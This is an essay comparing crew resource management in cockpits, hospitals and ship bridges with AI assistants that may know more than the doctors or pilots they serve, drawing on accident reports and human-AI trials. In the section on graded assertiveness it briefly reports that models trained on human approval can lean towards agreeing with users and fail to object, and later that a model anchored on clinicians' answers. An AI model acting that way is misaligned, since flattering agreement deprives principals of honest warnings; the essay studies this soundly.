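# When the AI Assistant Knows More Than the Person It Serves: Warnings, Deference and Rubber-Stamping

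## Speaking up in cockpits and hospitals, and what changes when the assistant knows more

Crew resource management (CRM) is training, begun in aviation and later adopted in medicine, that teaches crews to share information, challenge errors and accept challenges. Much of it deals with cases where a junior team member thinks the person in charge is making a mistake. A related situation now arises with AI assistants, when a doctor or pilot gives an instruction and the assistant has information suggesting that the instruction is wrong. The principal is the person whose instructions the assistant follows and who has the right to decide. An objection is the assistant's statement that an instruction or plan looks mistaken, made before anyone carries it out.

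A human junior usually knows less than the senior, but an AI assistant may know more than its principal, at least about some tasks, and still work under that principal's authority. The lessons from some forty years of work on human crews may therefore only partly apply to AI assistants.

### Why aviation began to train people to speak up

Early airline captains worked on their own, and airlines selected them for their independence. According to Shively, Lachter and colleagues in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, jet engines and better avionics had cut mechanical accidents so far by the 1970s that crews caused most new accidents. One airliner ran out of fuel. Another crashed while its crew was preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear light. Industry and government responded in the 1980s with a new kind of team training. The early courses borrowed from business-school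 seminars on personality and leadership style, and pilots did not much like them. Airlines later shifted the training to behaviour that an instructor can observe and grade in a simulator.

A central idea in this training is the authority gradient, the difference in rank or status between members of a team. When the gradient is steep, junior members hesitate to contradict senior ones.

Air Florida Flight 90 is a standard example. On January 13, 1982, the Boeing 737 began its takeoff from Washington National Airport with snow or ice on its wings and its engine anti-ice system off. Ice had blocked the engines' pressure probes, so the gauges for engine pressure ratio, an indication of thrust, showed about 2.04 when the true value was about 1.70. The first officer was flying the takeoff. *Boeing 737-200*, a case history from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the cockpit exchange to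 the second. At 15:59:58 the first officer remarked on a reading and asked whether it seemed right. Seven seconds later he said that it was not right, and the captain answered, "Yes it is, there is eighty" (knots). The first officer disagreed once more. At 16:00:20 he said "maybe it is", and then, after the captain called out 120 knots, "I don't know." The aircraft stalled soon after liftoff, struck a bridge and fell into the Potomac. The crash killed 78 people, including four in vehicles on the bridge.

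The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1982) that the first officer had clearly expressed his doubt and that the captain's failure to respond and reject the takeoff was a direct cause of the accident. It also judged that the first officer's comments "were not assertive", and thought a firmer statement might have moved the captain to act. According to its analysis, there was time for such a statement, because the crew could have stopped safely on the runway even from 120 knots.

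Flight 90 does not fit the usual story of a timid junior and an expert senior well. The first officer spoke up several times, and the captain had limited experience of winter flying. The two men differed more clearly in rank than in relevant skill. Investigators found only eight earlier occasions when the captain had, as captain, flown in or out in conditions conducive to icing, compared with two for the first officer.

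### How often juniors hold back, and why

The NTSB's 2011 *Aircraft Accident Report* on Empire Airlines Flight 8284, a cargo flight that crashed short of the runway at Lubbock, Texas, cites a 1983 survey by J. Wheale of 249 airline pilots in the United Kingdom. Nearly 40% of the first officers said that they had failed, more than once, to tell their captain about a safety concern. Their reasons included a wish to avoid conflict and deference to the captain's experience and authority. These are self-reports from before CRM had spread, and they do not show how many of the unspoken concerns were correct. The report also cites a review of US Navy mishaps between 1980 and 1990, in which crews with a gap of at least one rank made 21% more errors than crews of equal rank. Since rank and experience tend to go together, that figure cannot show whether the difference in rank or in experience led to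 the extra errors.

Estimates of the total harm from failing to speak up are even rougher. Eugen Tarnow, who compares the cockpit to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, argues that monitoring and challenging captains better might prevent up to 20% of airplane accidents.

"Deference to the captain's experience and authority" covers two motives. A first officer may keep quiet because the captain is in charge, or because the captain is probably right. The second motive was at least plausible on the Empire flight. The captain had 13,935 flight hours and the first officer 2,109, and colleagues called him a "guru". When the stall warning sounded, company policy required a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away). The first officer asked whether she should go around, and he said no. She later told the NTSB that she had phrased it as a question to avoid stepping on toes, and that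 she trusted he was making the right decisions.

Fabre and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, measured the two motives separately. They gave seventeen student pilots, all close to qualifying, fifty landing situations at four levels of risk and asked them each time whether to continue or go around. The students decided first alone and then alongside a uniformed Airbus A380 captain, who had been scripted to land in all but the most extreme cases. His presence made the students more willing to land in moderately risky situations even before they knew his choice. Once they learned that he would land, they took more risk in highly risky situations too. This later shift was larger among students who saw the captain as more authoritarian, but it had almost no relation to how trustworthy they thought he was (a correlation of 0.109, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one; p = 0.677).

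The experiment is better evidence that rank has its own influence than that trust has none. With seventeen participants, the measured correlation with trust of 0.109 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.55. All the students were also rating a captain with an imposing job, so their trust in him may have varied little. Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues (1998), in *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, offer a mechanism that would make the two influences harder to separate anyway. They trace the behaviour of overbearing captains and meek first officers to status generalization, in which people treat a mark of status as a sign of competence.

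An AI assistant holds no rank, so people will find it easy to overrule if they defer mainly to rank. But if they defer mainly to skill, or to the appearance of it, a well-informed assistant may get more deference than any first officer has.

### Graded assertiveness

The standard remedy for a steep authority gradient is graded assertiveness, in which the junior starts politely and becomes more direct, by agreed steps, until the senior responds. Permission to speak does not seem to be enough. During an approach, either pilot can call for a go-around and the crew must comply, but Fabre notes in *How does the cockpit pecking order impact decision-making during the final approach* (The Conversation) that first officers make the call less often than captains.

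One common version has four steps, which trainers abbreviate as PACE: probe, alert, challenge, emergency. Suppose a first officer is flying an approach much like the one at Lubbock, and the aircraft has become too slow. She begins with a probe, the only step the Empire first officer reached. She asks, "Have you seen our speed?", which lets the captain notice the problem himself. If nothing changes, she gives an alert, which states the fact and the danger: "We are eighteen knots below approach speed and close to a stall." Next comes a challenge, which names the listener and the action: "Captain, this approach is unstable. We must go around now." If he still does not respond, she treats it as an emergency, announcing "Going around" as she adds power.

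Hospitals teach a shorter series of escalating warnings, known as CUS after its key words. A nurse who thinks a prescribed dose is ten times too high tells the doctor that she is *concerned* about it, then that she is *uncomfortable* giving it, and finally that this is a *safety* issue, a phrase colleagues have learned to treat as a signal to stop.

Pilots can read about the steps and still be unable to use them. The Empire first officer's course had included slides urging pilots to speak up, but she could not remember whether it had covered assertiveness. The NTSB recommended role-play or simulator exercises in which first officers would practise voicing concerns and captains would practise leading in a way that supports them.

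### What the remedy takes for granted

Graded assertiveness rests on four assumptions: the speaker is reluctant, the listener is more skilled, the listener can check the claim, and speaking has a social cost. These assumptions hold well enough for a first officer and a captain, but they fail to different degrees for an AI assistant that knows more than the person it serves.

Reluctance to speak up is the easiest part of the comparison to drop, because an assistant has no chief pilot to fear. Shively and colleagues assume that automation will not be afraid to speak up, and they see the difficulty as getting the human to listen appropriately. But developers train language models partly on human approval, and such models can lean towards agreeing with the user, so an assistant may still fail to object when it should. Assertiveness training would not fix this, because it was meant to overcome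 fear.

Escalation is fairly safe in a cockpit because the captain is usually skilled enough to recognise a bad challenge and reject it. A listener who knows less than the speaker is less able to do this, so a more forceful objection sways them just as much when it is wrong as when it is right. An assistant that is better than its principal on average will still sometimes be wrong, and in those cases the principal would have to recognise the error and reject the advice.

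Whether the listener can check a claim is a separate matter from who is more skilled. On Flight 90, the captain could have checked by glancing at the other engine instruments. The NTSB pointed out that rotation speeds, exhaust temperature and fuel flow would all have been reading lower than normal for takeoff, and it found no positive evidence that the captain had compared them. A less skilled listener can often make such checks too. For example, someone who isn't a pharmacist can confirm that a patient's chart lists an allergy. Other objections are harder to check. If an assistant advises against a drug because of a faint pattern across thousands of records, the doctor can accept or reject the advice but can hardly verify it at the bedside.

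Crew resource management (CRM) tries to make contradicting the captain less uncomfortable, but that discomfort also makes an objection more informative. A junior who finds it painful to object will tend to do so only when fairly sure, so the captain learns something from the fact that the junior has spoken at all. Software can raise a hundred objections a day without discomfort, so the principal learns much less from the appearance of one. The principal can also dismiss a message on a screen without embarrassing anyone, and might therefore ignore software's objections more often than a colleague's.

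### Authority, skill and knowing what is wanted

CRM also doesn't need to distinguish whether a first officer is deferring to the captain's right to decide, skill at the task, or knowledge of what the principal wants. The captain normally has the first two, and has the third because the captain sets the crew's aims within company rules. When an AI assistant is more skilled than the person it serves, that person no longer has all three.

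Shively and colleagues use the example of a flight diverted for a sick passenger. The automation may be far better at comparing fuel, weather and distance for each possible airport, while the pilot may know more about the hospitals nearby. The pilot also remains in command, and Shively and colleagues expect that to continue for the foreseeable future. The pilot has good reason to give weight to an objection that the aircraft cannot reach the chosen airport with safe reserves, because the automation is strong at that kind of calculation. An objection that a nearer airport would be better may not account for the purpose of the diversion. The same assistant can therefore deserve a great deal of deference on means and rather little on ends, but the pilot has the right to decide in both cases.

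James Albright, a pilot who writes on crew behaviour, uses "inverted authority gradient" for a cockpit in which the first officer is effectively in command, usually because the captain lacks experience, confidence or assertiveness. In the sense that matters for AI, the party with less formal authority is more competent at the task, so the principal may defer to the subordinate without being pressured or asked to. Some human crews also have a junior member who is the expert, which makes them a useful comparison.

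### Objections that nobody examines

Automation researchers have names for what can go wrong when people rely on a machine's judgment. A doctor using a prescribing assistant can illustrate all of these problems.

- Automation bias is using an automated cue as a substitute for looking at and weighing the other evidence. The doctor sees that the assistant has approved a prescription and does not open the patient's chart.
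- A commission error is acting on automated advice or a warning that is wrong. The assistant warns of a drug interaction that does not exist, and the doctor withdraws a drug that the patient needs.
- An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not mention it. The assistant overlooks an allergy, and so does the doctor.
- Rubber-stamping is accepting the assistant's objections at the same rate whether they are right or wrong. Of fifty objections, forty are right and ten wrong, and the doctor accepts thirty-six of the forty and nine of the ten.

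In the last example both rates are 90%, and the problem is that they are equal. A doctor who accepted all forty sound objections and only one of the ten bad ones would still follow the assistant often, but she would be weighing what it told her. The broader terms for the two kinds of mistake are overreliance, which is following the assistant when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right.

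When an assistant knows more than its principal, the main danger may shift from objections that go unspoken to objections that people obey without examining them, because the assistant raised them. This is plausible because the assistant is not afraid to speak and the principal is less able to judge what it says. But people can also dismiss objections without examining them, as the captain of Flight 90 did with his first officer's. If principals treat correct warnings from software the same way, the larger danger is underreliance, and making people more suspicious of their assistants would make it worse. To tell which danger is larger, we need to know first whether the assistant or the principal was in fact the better judge, and then how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

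## Establishing who knows more, task by task

An AI assistant may know more than a doctor about drug interactions and less about the patient in the room, so it makes sense to ask who knows more about each task. The most direct way to find out is for researchers to give the same cases to doctors alone, to the AI alone, and to doctors working with the AI. Graders then mark the answers without knowing who or what wrote them, since a grader who knew might favour one side.

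Researchers call it human augmentation when people do better with the AI than without it, and human-AI synergy when the combination also beats the AI alone. A study that never tests the AI alone can show augmentation, but it can't show whether the AI is better at the task than the person it serves, because nobody has measured the AI's own skill.

### Trials with doctors

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran the comparison in late 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. All could use their normal references, and half could also use GPT-4.

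The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the doctors with GPT-4 were 2 points ahead, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 4 points behind to 8 points ahead. GPT-4 by itself, with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand, had a median score of 92%. It clearly outperformed the doctors on these cases, but access to it helped them little or not at all.

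The trial does not show why. The doctors may have prompted poorly and gotten worse answers than the researchers did, or they may have seen correct suggestions and dismissed them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial tested neither explanation. Only the second would be underreliance as defined earlier, because in the first the doctors would not have received good advice to reject.

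The same group ran a second trial on management (deciding what to do for a patient) rather than diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 92 physicians five cases, and expert panels drew up marking schemes that credited any reasonable answer. The schemes were very long, so a score near 40% does not mean poor care. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. This time the physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

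The evidence that GPT-4 knew more than the doctors is weaker for management than for diagnosis. On management, it scored about 7 points higher than unaided physicians, with an interval from −0.7 to 15.4. The graders also took no marks off for wrong answers, which favours the long answers that language models usually write. Treatment decisions are also hard to mark. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium* that when a second expert reviews a case and disagrees, it is not always possible to establish objectively who was right.

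Everett, Bunning and colleagues followed up the disappointing diagnostic result in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026). They reused the earlier cases and marking scheme but gave GPT-4 instructions for working with a clinician. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis. The researchers randomised 70 clinicians to two versions of this workflow. In the AI-first version, 27 clinicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the AI-second version, 43 clinicians wrote an answer, pasted it into the system, read the AI's response and then revised their answer or kept it.

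Clinicians averaged 85% in the AI-first workflow, 82% in the AI-second workflow and 75% with ordinary references. The AI alone averaged 87% over 30 responses. The paper's summary gives 90% for the AI, but that is close to its median of 89.5%, while the clinicians' figures are averages. The trial found augmentation, because clinicians scored higher with the AI than without it, but no synergy, because neither workflow beat the AI alone. The AI's lead over the two workflows was small enough to be chance.

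The 75% baseline comes from the AI-second group's first answers, before they saw the AI's response. Their gain of about 7 points therefore includes any gain from looking at the case again. The AI-first group's gain does not include this effect, because it compares their answers with the first answers of different people.

The gap was wider in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, a 2026 trial on difficult kidney cases. Clinicians put the correct diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases unaided and 57.5% with AI support, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. The clinicians saw fixed suggestions instead of prompting a chatbot, so poor prompting is unlikely to explain the remaining gap of about 20 points.

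### An assistant that hears the instruction first

Everett and colleagues also checked whether the model in their AI-second workflow had followed their instruction to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses contained all three of the clinician's in 3% of cases when it went first and in 48% when it had already received the clinician's answer. This difference affects how anyone should measure an assistant's skill.

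To measure what the AI knows, researchers have to collect its answer before it sees the person's. But an assistant that objects to an instruction has already seen it, and the instruction may bias its analysis towards what the principal already thinks. Its score when working alone may therefore overstate how good its objections will be. A fair test for an objecting assistant would include a fourth condition, in which the AI reviews both the case and the doctor's proposed plan.

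### When the pair does worse than its better member

The trials with doctors fit a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores.

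Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better partner by 0.23. They beat both partners by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One experiment in the collection used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to trust the AI over themselves, but their pooled data cannot confirm this.

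In tasks where each answer is simply right or wrong, we can write the effect of the person's involvement as:

accuracy of the pair = accuracy of the AI + AI errors the person repairs − correct AI answers the person spoils

On balance, people's changes to the AI's answers lowered accuracy by four percentage points with the hotel reviews and raised it by seventeen with the birds. Whenever the AI is more accurate alone than with a person, the person's changes are lowering accuracy on average.

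The average loss in the 2024 analysis was less stable than the headline figure suggests. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The experiments also varied a great deal. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who did the 2024 analysis, found a loss again in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers generative AI and uses an almost entirely different set of studies. They report that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner by 0.35, or by 0.20 when outlying experiments were left out.

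The 2026 estimate of the loss is based on only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the rest did not measure how the AI performed alone. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and people checked 30 papers at each stage. The finding is useful mainly because it agrees with the earlier one, which people compiled by hand.

There are exceptions, particularly when the task is to write something rather than choose an answer. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. AI drafts that physicians had revised scored higher than both the physicians' own texts and the unrevised drafts.

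### Lower accuracy can still mean fewer disasters

A human reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still make patients better off. Suppose an assistant working alone gets 92 of 100 prescriptions right. A doctor reviews them and changes fourteen, correcting four of the eight errors but introducing errors into ten prescriptions that were fine. Accuracy falls to 86%. But if one of the four corrections prevented a tenfold overdose, and the ten new errors made those prescriptions only slightly worse, the review still benefits the patients overall.

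Vaccaro and colleagues make this argument in the 2024 paper for fields such as radiology, where a rare mistake can have extremely serious consequences. They suggest performance measures that account for how likely different errors are and how much harm each would do.

This is a reason to check which errors people catch, but it does not by itself justify human review. A doctor's changes could just as well turn a safe prescription into a dangerous one. The trials by Goh, Everett and their colleagues cannot settle this, because their graders awarded points for good answers and did not weight mistakes by harm. Everett and colleagues found that the AI reduced the number of very low scores among clinicians. That suggests the AI can catch some of the doctors' worst mistakes, but we would also need to know how often doctors catch the AI's. A hospital could find out by asking blinded graders to estimate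 how much harm each error that a doctor corrected or introduced would have caused.

### Why a better score does not settle a case

An average is also a poor guide to whether the assistant is right in a particular case. Everett and colleagues found that the model could give different clinicians different diagnoses for the same case. In one exchange, it said that a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F had a fever, then dropped the claim when the clinician corrected it.

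The person using the assistant may also differ from the average person in a trial. Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard compared an AI model with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, the model did better than 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, so roughly one in five radiologists was at least as good as the model.

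Written test cases also leave out the work of finding the facts. Goh and colleagues warn that clinicians had already selected and summarised the information in the study's diagnostic cases. In practice, someone has to question and examine the patient and decide what is relevant. Giving both the doctor and the AI a complete summary removes an advantage the doctor would have in the clinic, so the AI looks stronger than it would be there.

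Missing context seems to be a common source of failure in real prescribing. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) identified 178 failures by a language model across 148 patients in Britain's health service. Failures to reason about the patient's context outnumbered factual errors six to one.

Goh and colleagues give a management example in which doctors find, by chance, a two-centimetre nodule in a patient's upper lung. Its size and position make cancer fairly likely, but the best next step depends on the patient. It may be an immediate biopsy for someone who is unlikely to come back, a scan for someone who wants to avoid an invasive procedure, or repeated imaging for someone with a short life expectancy. An assistant can know that all of these considerations matter without knowing which applies. It can still help by raising them. In the management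 trial, physicians with GPT-4 also scored higher on questions about the particular case, at 42.4% compared with 34.9%.

### One prescription, taken apart

Suppose a family doctor tells an assistant to prescribe a week of ibuprofen for a 78-year-old woman with a painful knee. Her record lists the blood-pressure drug ramipril and the diuretic furosemide. Taking ibuprofen with both can injure the kidneys, so the assistant objects.

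*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which discusses how people and AI might divide scientific work, recommends asking which partner has shown more competence at each task and which has information the other lacks. For the prescription, we also need to ask who knows what the treatment is for.

| Part of the decision | Who probably knows more | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do these drugs interact? | Assistant | The interaction is well documented, and the record lists the drugs. |
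| Is her kidney function getting worse? | Assistant | It can compare years of test results in seconds. |
| Does she take everything on the list? | Doctor | She has just told the doctor that she stopped furosemide last month. |
| What is the treatment for? | Doctor | She wants to be able to stand at her daughter's wedding on Saturday. |
| How much risk is that worth? | Patient, through the doctor | This depends on what she values, so there is no accuracy score to compare. |

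The first two rows concern skill at means, and they are guesses until someone runs the three-way comparison. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on 91 prescribing-error scenarios. According to a review, *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, pharmacists with the model found about 32% more drug-related problems than pharmacists alone, but the model alone did worse than the pharmacists, so the gradient was not inverted for that model and those pharmacists. A family doctor probably knows less about interactions than a pharmacist, and a newer model may do better than the one tested, so the same comparison could come out differently here.

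To test the first two rows, the clinic could take several hundred past prescriptions and have pharmacists establish which ones were unsafe. It would then compare the doctors, the assistant and the two together, giving the assistant only the records it would normally have. To test the third row, the clinic could ask a sample of patients what they take and see how often the record is wrong. If the record is often wrong, even an assistant with perfect knowledge of drug interactions will raise many mistaken objections.

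The last two rows concern goals. If the assistant objects that ibuprofen could harm the patient's kidneys, the doctor has good reason to check whether the danger remains now that the patient has stopped furosemide. If it objects that paracetamol would be a better choice, it is also assuming something about what the patient wants. She may have already tried paracetamol and still been unable to stand for long. The doctor can reject the second objection without claiming to know more pharmacology than the assistant.

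The doctor can also tell the assistant about the wedding and the furosemide. The assistant could then apply its skill to the right goal and look for a safer way to get her through Saturday, such as an anti-inflammatory gel. Some evidence supports dividing work this way. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI, too few to show a reliable gain. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations with some division of labour did better, relative to the stronger partner alone, than those without it (p = 0.031). They treat this as exploratory because they compared many features of the experiments without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

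## What happens in human crews when the junior is the expert

The doctor in the ibuprofen example has the right to decide, but the assistant knows more about the drugs. Human crews sometimes divide authority and skill in the same way, as when a veteran first officer flies with a captain who is new to the aircraft. Accident reports describe a few such crews in detail. They show how deference can go wrong but not how often it does, because nobody investigates flights where a captain took good advice from a better first officer and landed safely.

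### Truckee, 2021

On July 26, 2021, a Bombardier Challenger 605 business jet crashed while circling to land at Truckee, California, killing all six people on board. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the captain had 5,680 flight hours, 235 of them on that type of aircraft. The first officer had 14,308 flight hours, 4,410 of them on that type, and was also a certified flight instructor.

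The captain was flying, and the first officer's job was to monitor him and work the radio. But when air traffic control told the crew to fly a holding pattern, the captain was slow to respond, so the first officer started the turn himself.

Over the next few minutes the first officer prompted the captain repeatedly. The aircraft was too fast, so he suggested flying a full circle to slow down, which would also have given them more time and distance. The captain declined. Seconds later the captain asked for flaps once they were below 250 knots. The first officer proposed 230, in line with the aircraft's limit, and the captain agreed. Then the first officer told him to turn right until they were flying parallel to the runway, but had him level the wings much too early. The captain obeyed, which left them 57 degrees off the correct heading and without enough room to line up for landing.

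The captain rejected one good suggestion, accepted another and followed a bad instruction within about three and a half minutes. When he levelled the wings, he had not yet found the runway through the smoke, but his compass would have shown that he was well short of the right heading.

The first officer then moved from prompting to acting. He said that he would get the captain's speed under control for him, and engine power fell. About 25 seconds before impact, he began asking to take control of the airplane. The operator's manual required pilots to announce a transfer of control, but neither did, and the NTSB could not establish who was flying from then on. One of them, most likely the first officer, fully extended the spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift. The stall warning came on at a bank angle of 36 degrees; with the spoilers stowed, it would have come on at about 50 degrees.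 The captain asked, "What are you doing?" The first officer asked three times for control, and the left wing stalled.

The NTSB attributed the accident to the first officer's attempt to correct a bad approach with a steep turn, and to the captain's failure to intervene once he had recognised the error. Neither pilot called for a go-around, though either could have. The investigators noted that the first officer had acted as the captain's instructor throughout the flight, and thought this might explain why he wanted the controls. They also criticised the captain for a lack of assertiveness, a criticism usually made of first officers.

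The first officer was probably the better pilot of that aircraft, yet he made the errors immediately before the crash. The captain had noticed that something was wrong and had the authority to intervene. But he needed to overrule a more experienced colleague, and crew resource management courses built around timid juniors do little to prepare captains for that.

### Detroit, 1990

At Detroit, a captain let a far less experienced first officer take the lead. On December 3, 1990, his Northwest Airlines DC-9 got lost in fog while taxiing and strayed onto an active runway, where a Boeing 727 hit it during takeoff, killing eight people on the DC-9. The NTSB's *Runway Incursion and Collision, Northwest Airlines, Inc. Flights 1482 and 299* (1990) describes "a nearly complete and unintentional reversal of command roles" between the DC-9's pilots.

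The captain had about 23,000 flight hours, 4,000 of them on the DC-9, but he was making his first unsupervised flight after six years off for medical reasons. The first officer had about 4,685 hours, only 185 of them on the DC-9, and was still on probation with the airline. While they waited at the gate, he told the captain that he had ejected from aircraft twice and had retired from the Air Force as a lieutenant colonel. His military records support neither claim. When the captain asked whether he was experienced in Detroit operations, he said yes. After the accident, he explained that he had meant the radio frequencies and the procedure for leaving the gate, not the layout of the taxiways.

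The captain asked the first officer to help with the taxiing, which the NTSB considered entirely proper. The first officer was soon telling the captain where to turn, and he sounded sure even after he had lost track of their position. The captain had doubts and started to tell him to call the controller, but the first officer cut in to say which runway they were facing and that they could cross it. A minute later the captain gave the order in full, but the first officer did not carry it out. The tower cleared the Boeing for takeoff forty seconds later. The captain repeated the order and then called the controller himself, but by the time he got through, the Boeing was about to start its takeoff run.

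The pilots' website Code7700 classes this as an inverted authority gradient in its *case study nwa 1482 & 299*. The NTSB report supports the claim that the two men swapped roles, but it does not show that the first officer was more competent than the captain. He may have known the airport somewhat better, but much less well than he had let the captain believe. The captain deferred to him because of an impression of expertise that the first officer had created in under an hour of conversation.

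The captain could also have checked what he heard without knowing the airport. The first officer thought they were on a taxiway that ran northwest to southeast, but the compass would have shown that the aircraft had been heading due east for hundreds of feet.

The NTSB had seen a milder version in 1983, when a Korean Airlines DC-10 collided with a small Piper. The DC-10's first officer had more recent experience of the airport and was confident that they were on the correct runway. The captain was less certain, but the first officer's confidence influenced him to begin the takeoff. The NTSB had previously encouraged assertiveness training for first officers, and after this accident it added that captains had a matching responsibility to manage the crew.

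### Skill at something else

Even a deserved reputation for skill can mislead if the person earned it at a different task. In *An Excess of Skill?*, an article from New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority, safety adviser Carlton Campbell recalls the crash of a Tiger Moth, a vintage biplane, in Central Otago. The pilot in command had more than 400 flying hours. The commercial pilot in the front seat was better qualified in general but had never flown that type of aircraft. They followed a railway line, circled low to look at a train and flew into a valley. Both died in the crash.

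Campbell thinks the pilot in command probably deferred to the commercial pilot as the better flyer. This is a guess, since neither man survived and small aircraft like this one carry no voice recorder. But it would be an easy mistake to make, because a pilot can know that the other holds a commercial licence without knowing that he lacks experience on that type of aircraft. When Campbell flies with someone equally qualified who knows the aircraft better, he says beforehand that he will offer suggestions but won't take over, even in an emergency.

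People do not always defer to skill, however. Albright describes wealthy or powerful people who fly their own aircraft alongside far better pilots who are afraid to correct them. In 1994, Prince Charles was at the controls of a Royal Air Force jet landing on the Scottish island of Islay, with an instructor formally in command. The jet crossed the start of the 4,084-foot runway 32 knots too fast, with a tailwind, and touched down with only 1,700 feet left. The instructor had the skill and authority to intervene, but he let the landing continue. Albright supposes that he felt great pressure not to call off a royal landing, though this is not the instructor's own account.

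### Ship masters and harbour pilots

In shipping, an expert regularly works under someone else's command. A harbour pilot comes aboard to guide a ship through local waters, which the pilot usually knows much better than the ship's master does. But the master remains in command and is supposed to monitor the pilot.

On November 7, 2007, the container ship *Cosco Busan* left Oakland in thick fog with a pilot aboard and struck a tower of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge. About 53,500 gallons of fuel oil spilled into the bay, and the cleanup cost more than $70 million. Jones told the NTSB in *Actions of the Pilot and the Master* that the pilot had 26 years' experience and had passed under the bridge thousands of times. The master had never been to San Francisco and had joined the ship two weeks earlier.

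The NTSB found that prescription medications had impaired the pilot's thinking. It also blamed the lack of a thorough briefing between the pilot and the master before departure. The Los Angeles Times' *Crew errors contributed to oil spill in San Francisco Bay* reports that they had not discussed a safe speed or extra precautions for the fog, and that investigators said the master depended more on the pilot because he was inexperienced in the bay. Seatrade Maritime's *Coast Guard points finger at Cosco Busan pilot* reports that the US Coast Guard also listed the master's failure to monitor the pilot adequately among the main causes.

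A master who has never seen a harbour can hardly check a pilot's every turn, but he can watch for signs that the pilot is struggling. Shortly before the Cosco Busan hit a bridge tower, the pilot asked the master what the red triangles at the bridge meant on the ship's electronic chart, according to the NTSB's *Allision of Hong Kong-Registered Containership M/V Cosco Busan with the Delta Tower* (2009). They marked buoys on either side of the tower. Professional Mariner's *Cosco Busan investigators point to problems with Coast Guard medical evaluations* reports that the conversation ended in a misunderstanding about where the tower was. The pilot may just have been unfamiliar with the chart system. But he had passed under the bridge thousands of times, so a question about where it was gave the master good reason to slow down and ask whether the pilot was sure of the ship's position.

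The Transportation Safety Board of Canada had studied the same relationship in the 1990s. Its report, *The operational relationship between ship masters/watchkeeping officers and marine pilots*, opens with the container ship *Concert Express*, which ran aground in dense fog in Halifax Harbour in 1992 while under a pilot's direction. The study led the board to ask the government, in *TSB Recommendation M95-09*, to make trainee ship's officers demonstrate skills in bridge resource management, the maritime counterpart of CRM. The requirement to demonstrate these skills suggests the board thought officers must practise working with a pilot, as well as know that the master is in charge. In March 2026 the board still rated the government's response as unsatisfactory.

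### Who should act and who should watch

Airline accidents provide some statistical evidence on whether the more skilled person should do the task or monitor it. The two pilots usually alternate between flying and monitoring from one flight to the next. If it made no difference who was flying, the captain should be flying in about half of accidents and the first officer in the other half.

Becker and Ayton (2024), in *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents*, examined 841 accidents and serious incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2020. Significantly more of these events and deaths occurred when the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring. They also cite an earlier NTSB review of 37 major accidents in which US airline crews had played a part. The captain was flying in 30 of them.

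This pattern may partly reflect which flights captains choose to fly themselves. The captain decides who takes the controls, and a captain who keeps the hardest landings will have more accidents for that reason alone. Becker and Ayton note that rules require the captain to fly only in rare cases, but captains may still choose to take the controls on difficult days.

There is also some evidence that captains are better monitors. *Role Playing* (Werfelman, 2018) summarises a research review in which captains and first officers made errors at similar rates, but captains detected more errors. In a simulator study that Becker and Ayton describe, 62 airline pilots approached a runway with a tailwind above the company's limit for landing. When monitoring, captains called off the landing significantly more often than first officers did, but rank made no significant difference among the pilots who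 were flying.

As with the Navy mishaps, rank and experience go together here, so we cannot tell from these results which of the two makes captains better monitors. If it is mainly experience, a well-informed assistant should monitor well too, but if it is mainly authority, people may ignore the assistant even when it spots errors.

### What carries over to an AI assistant

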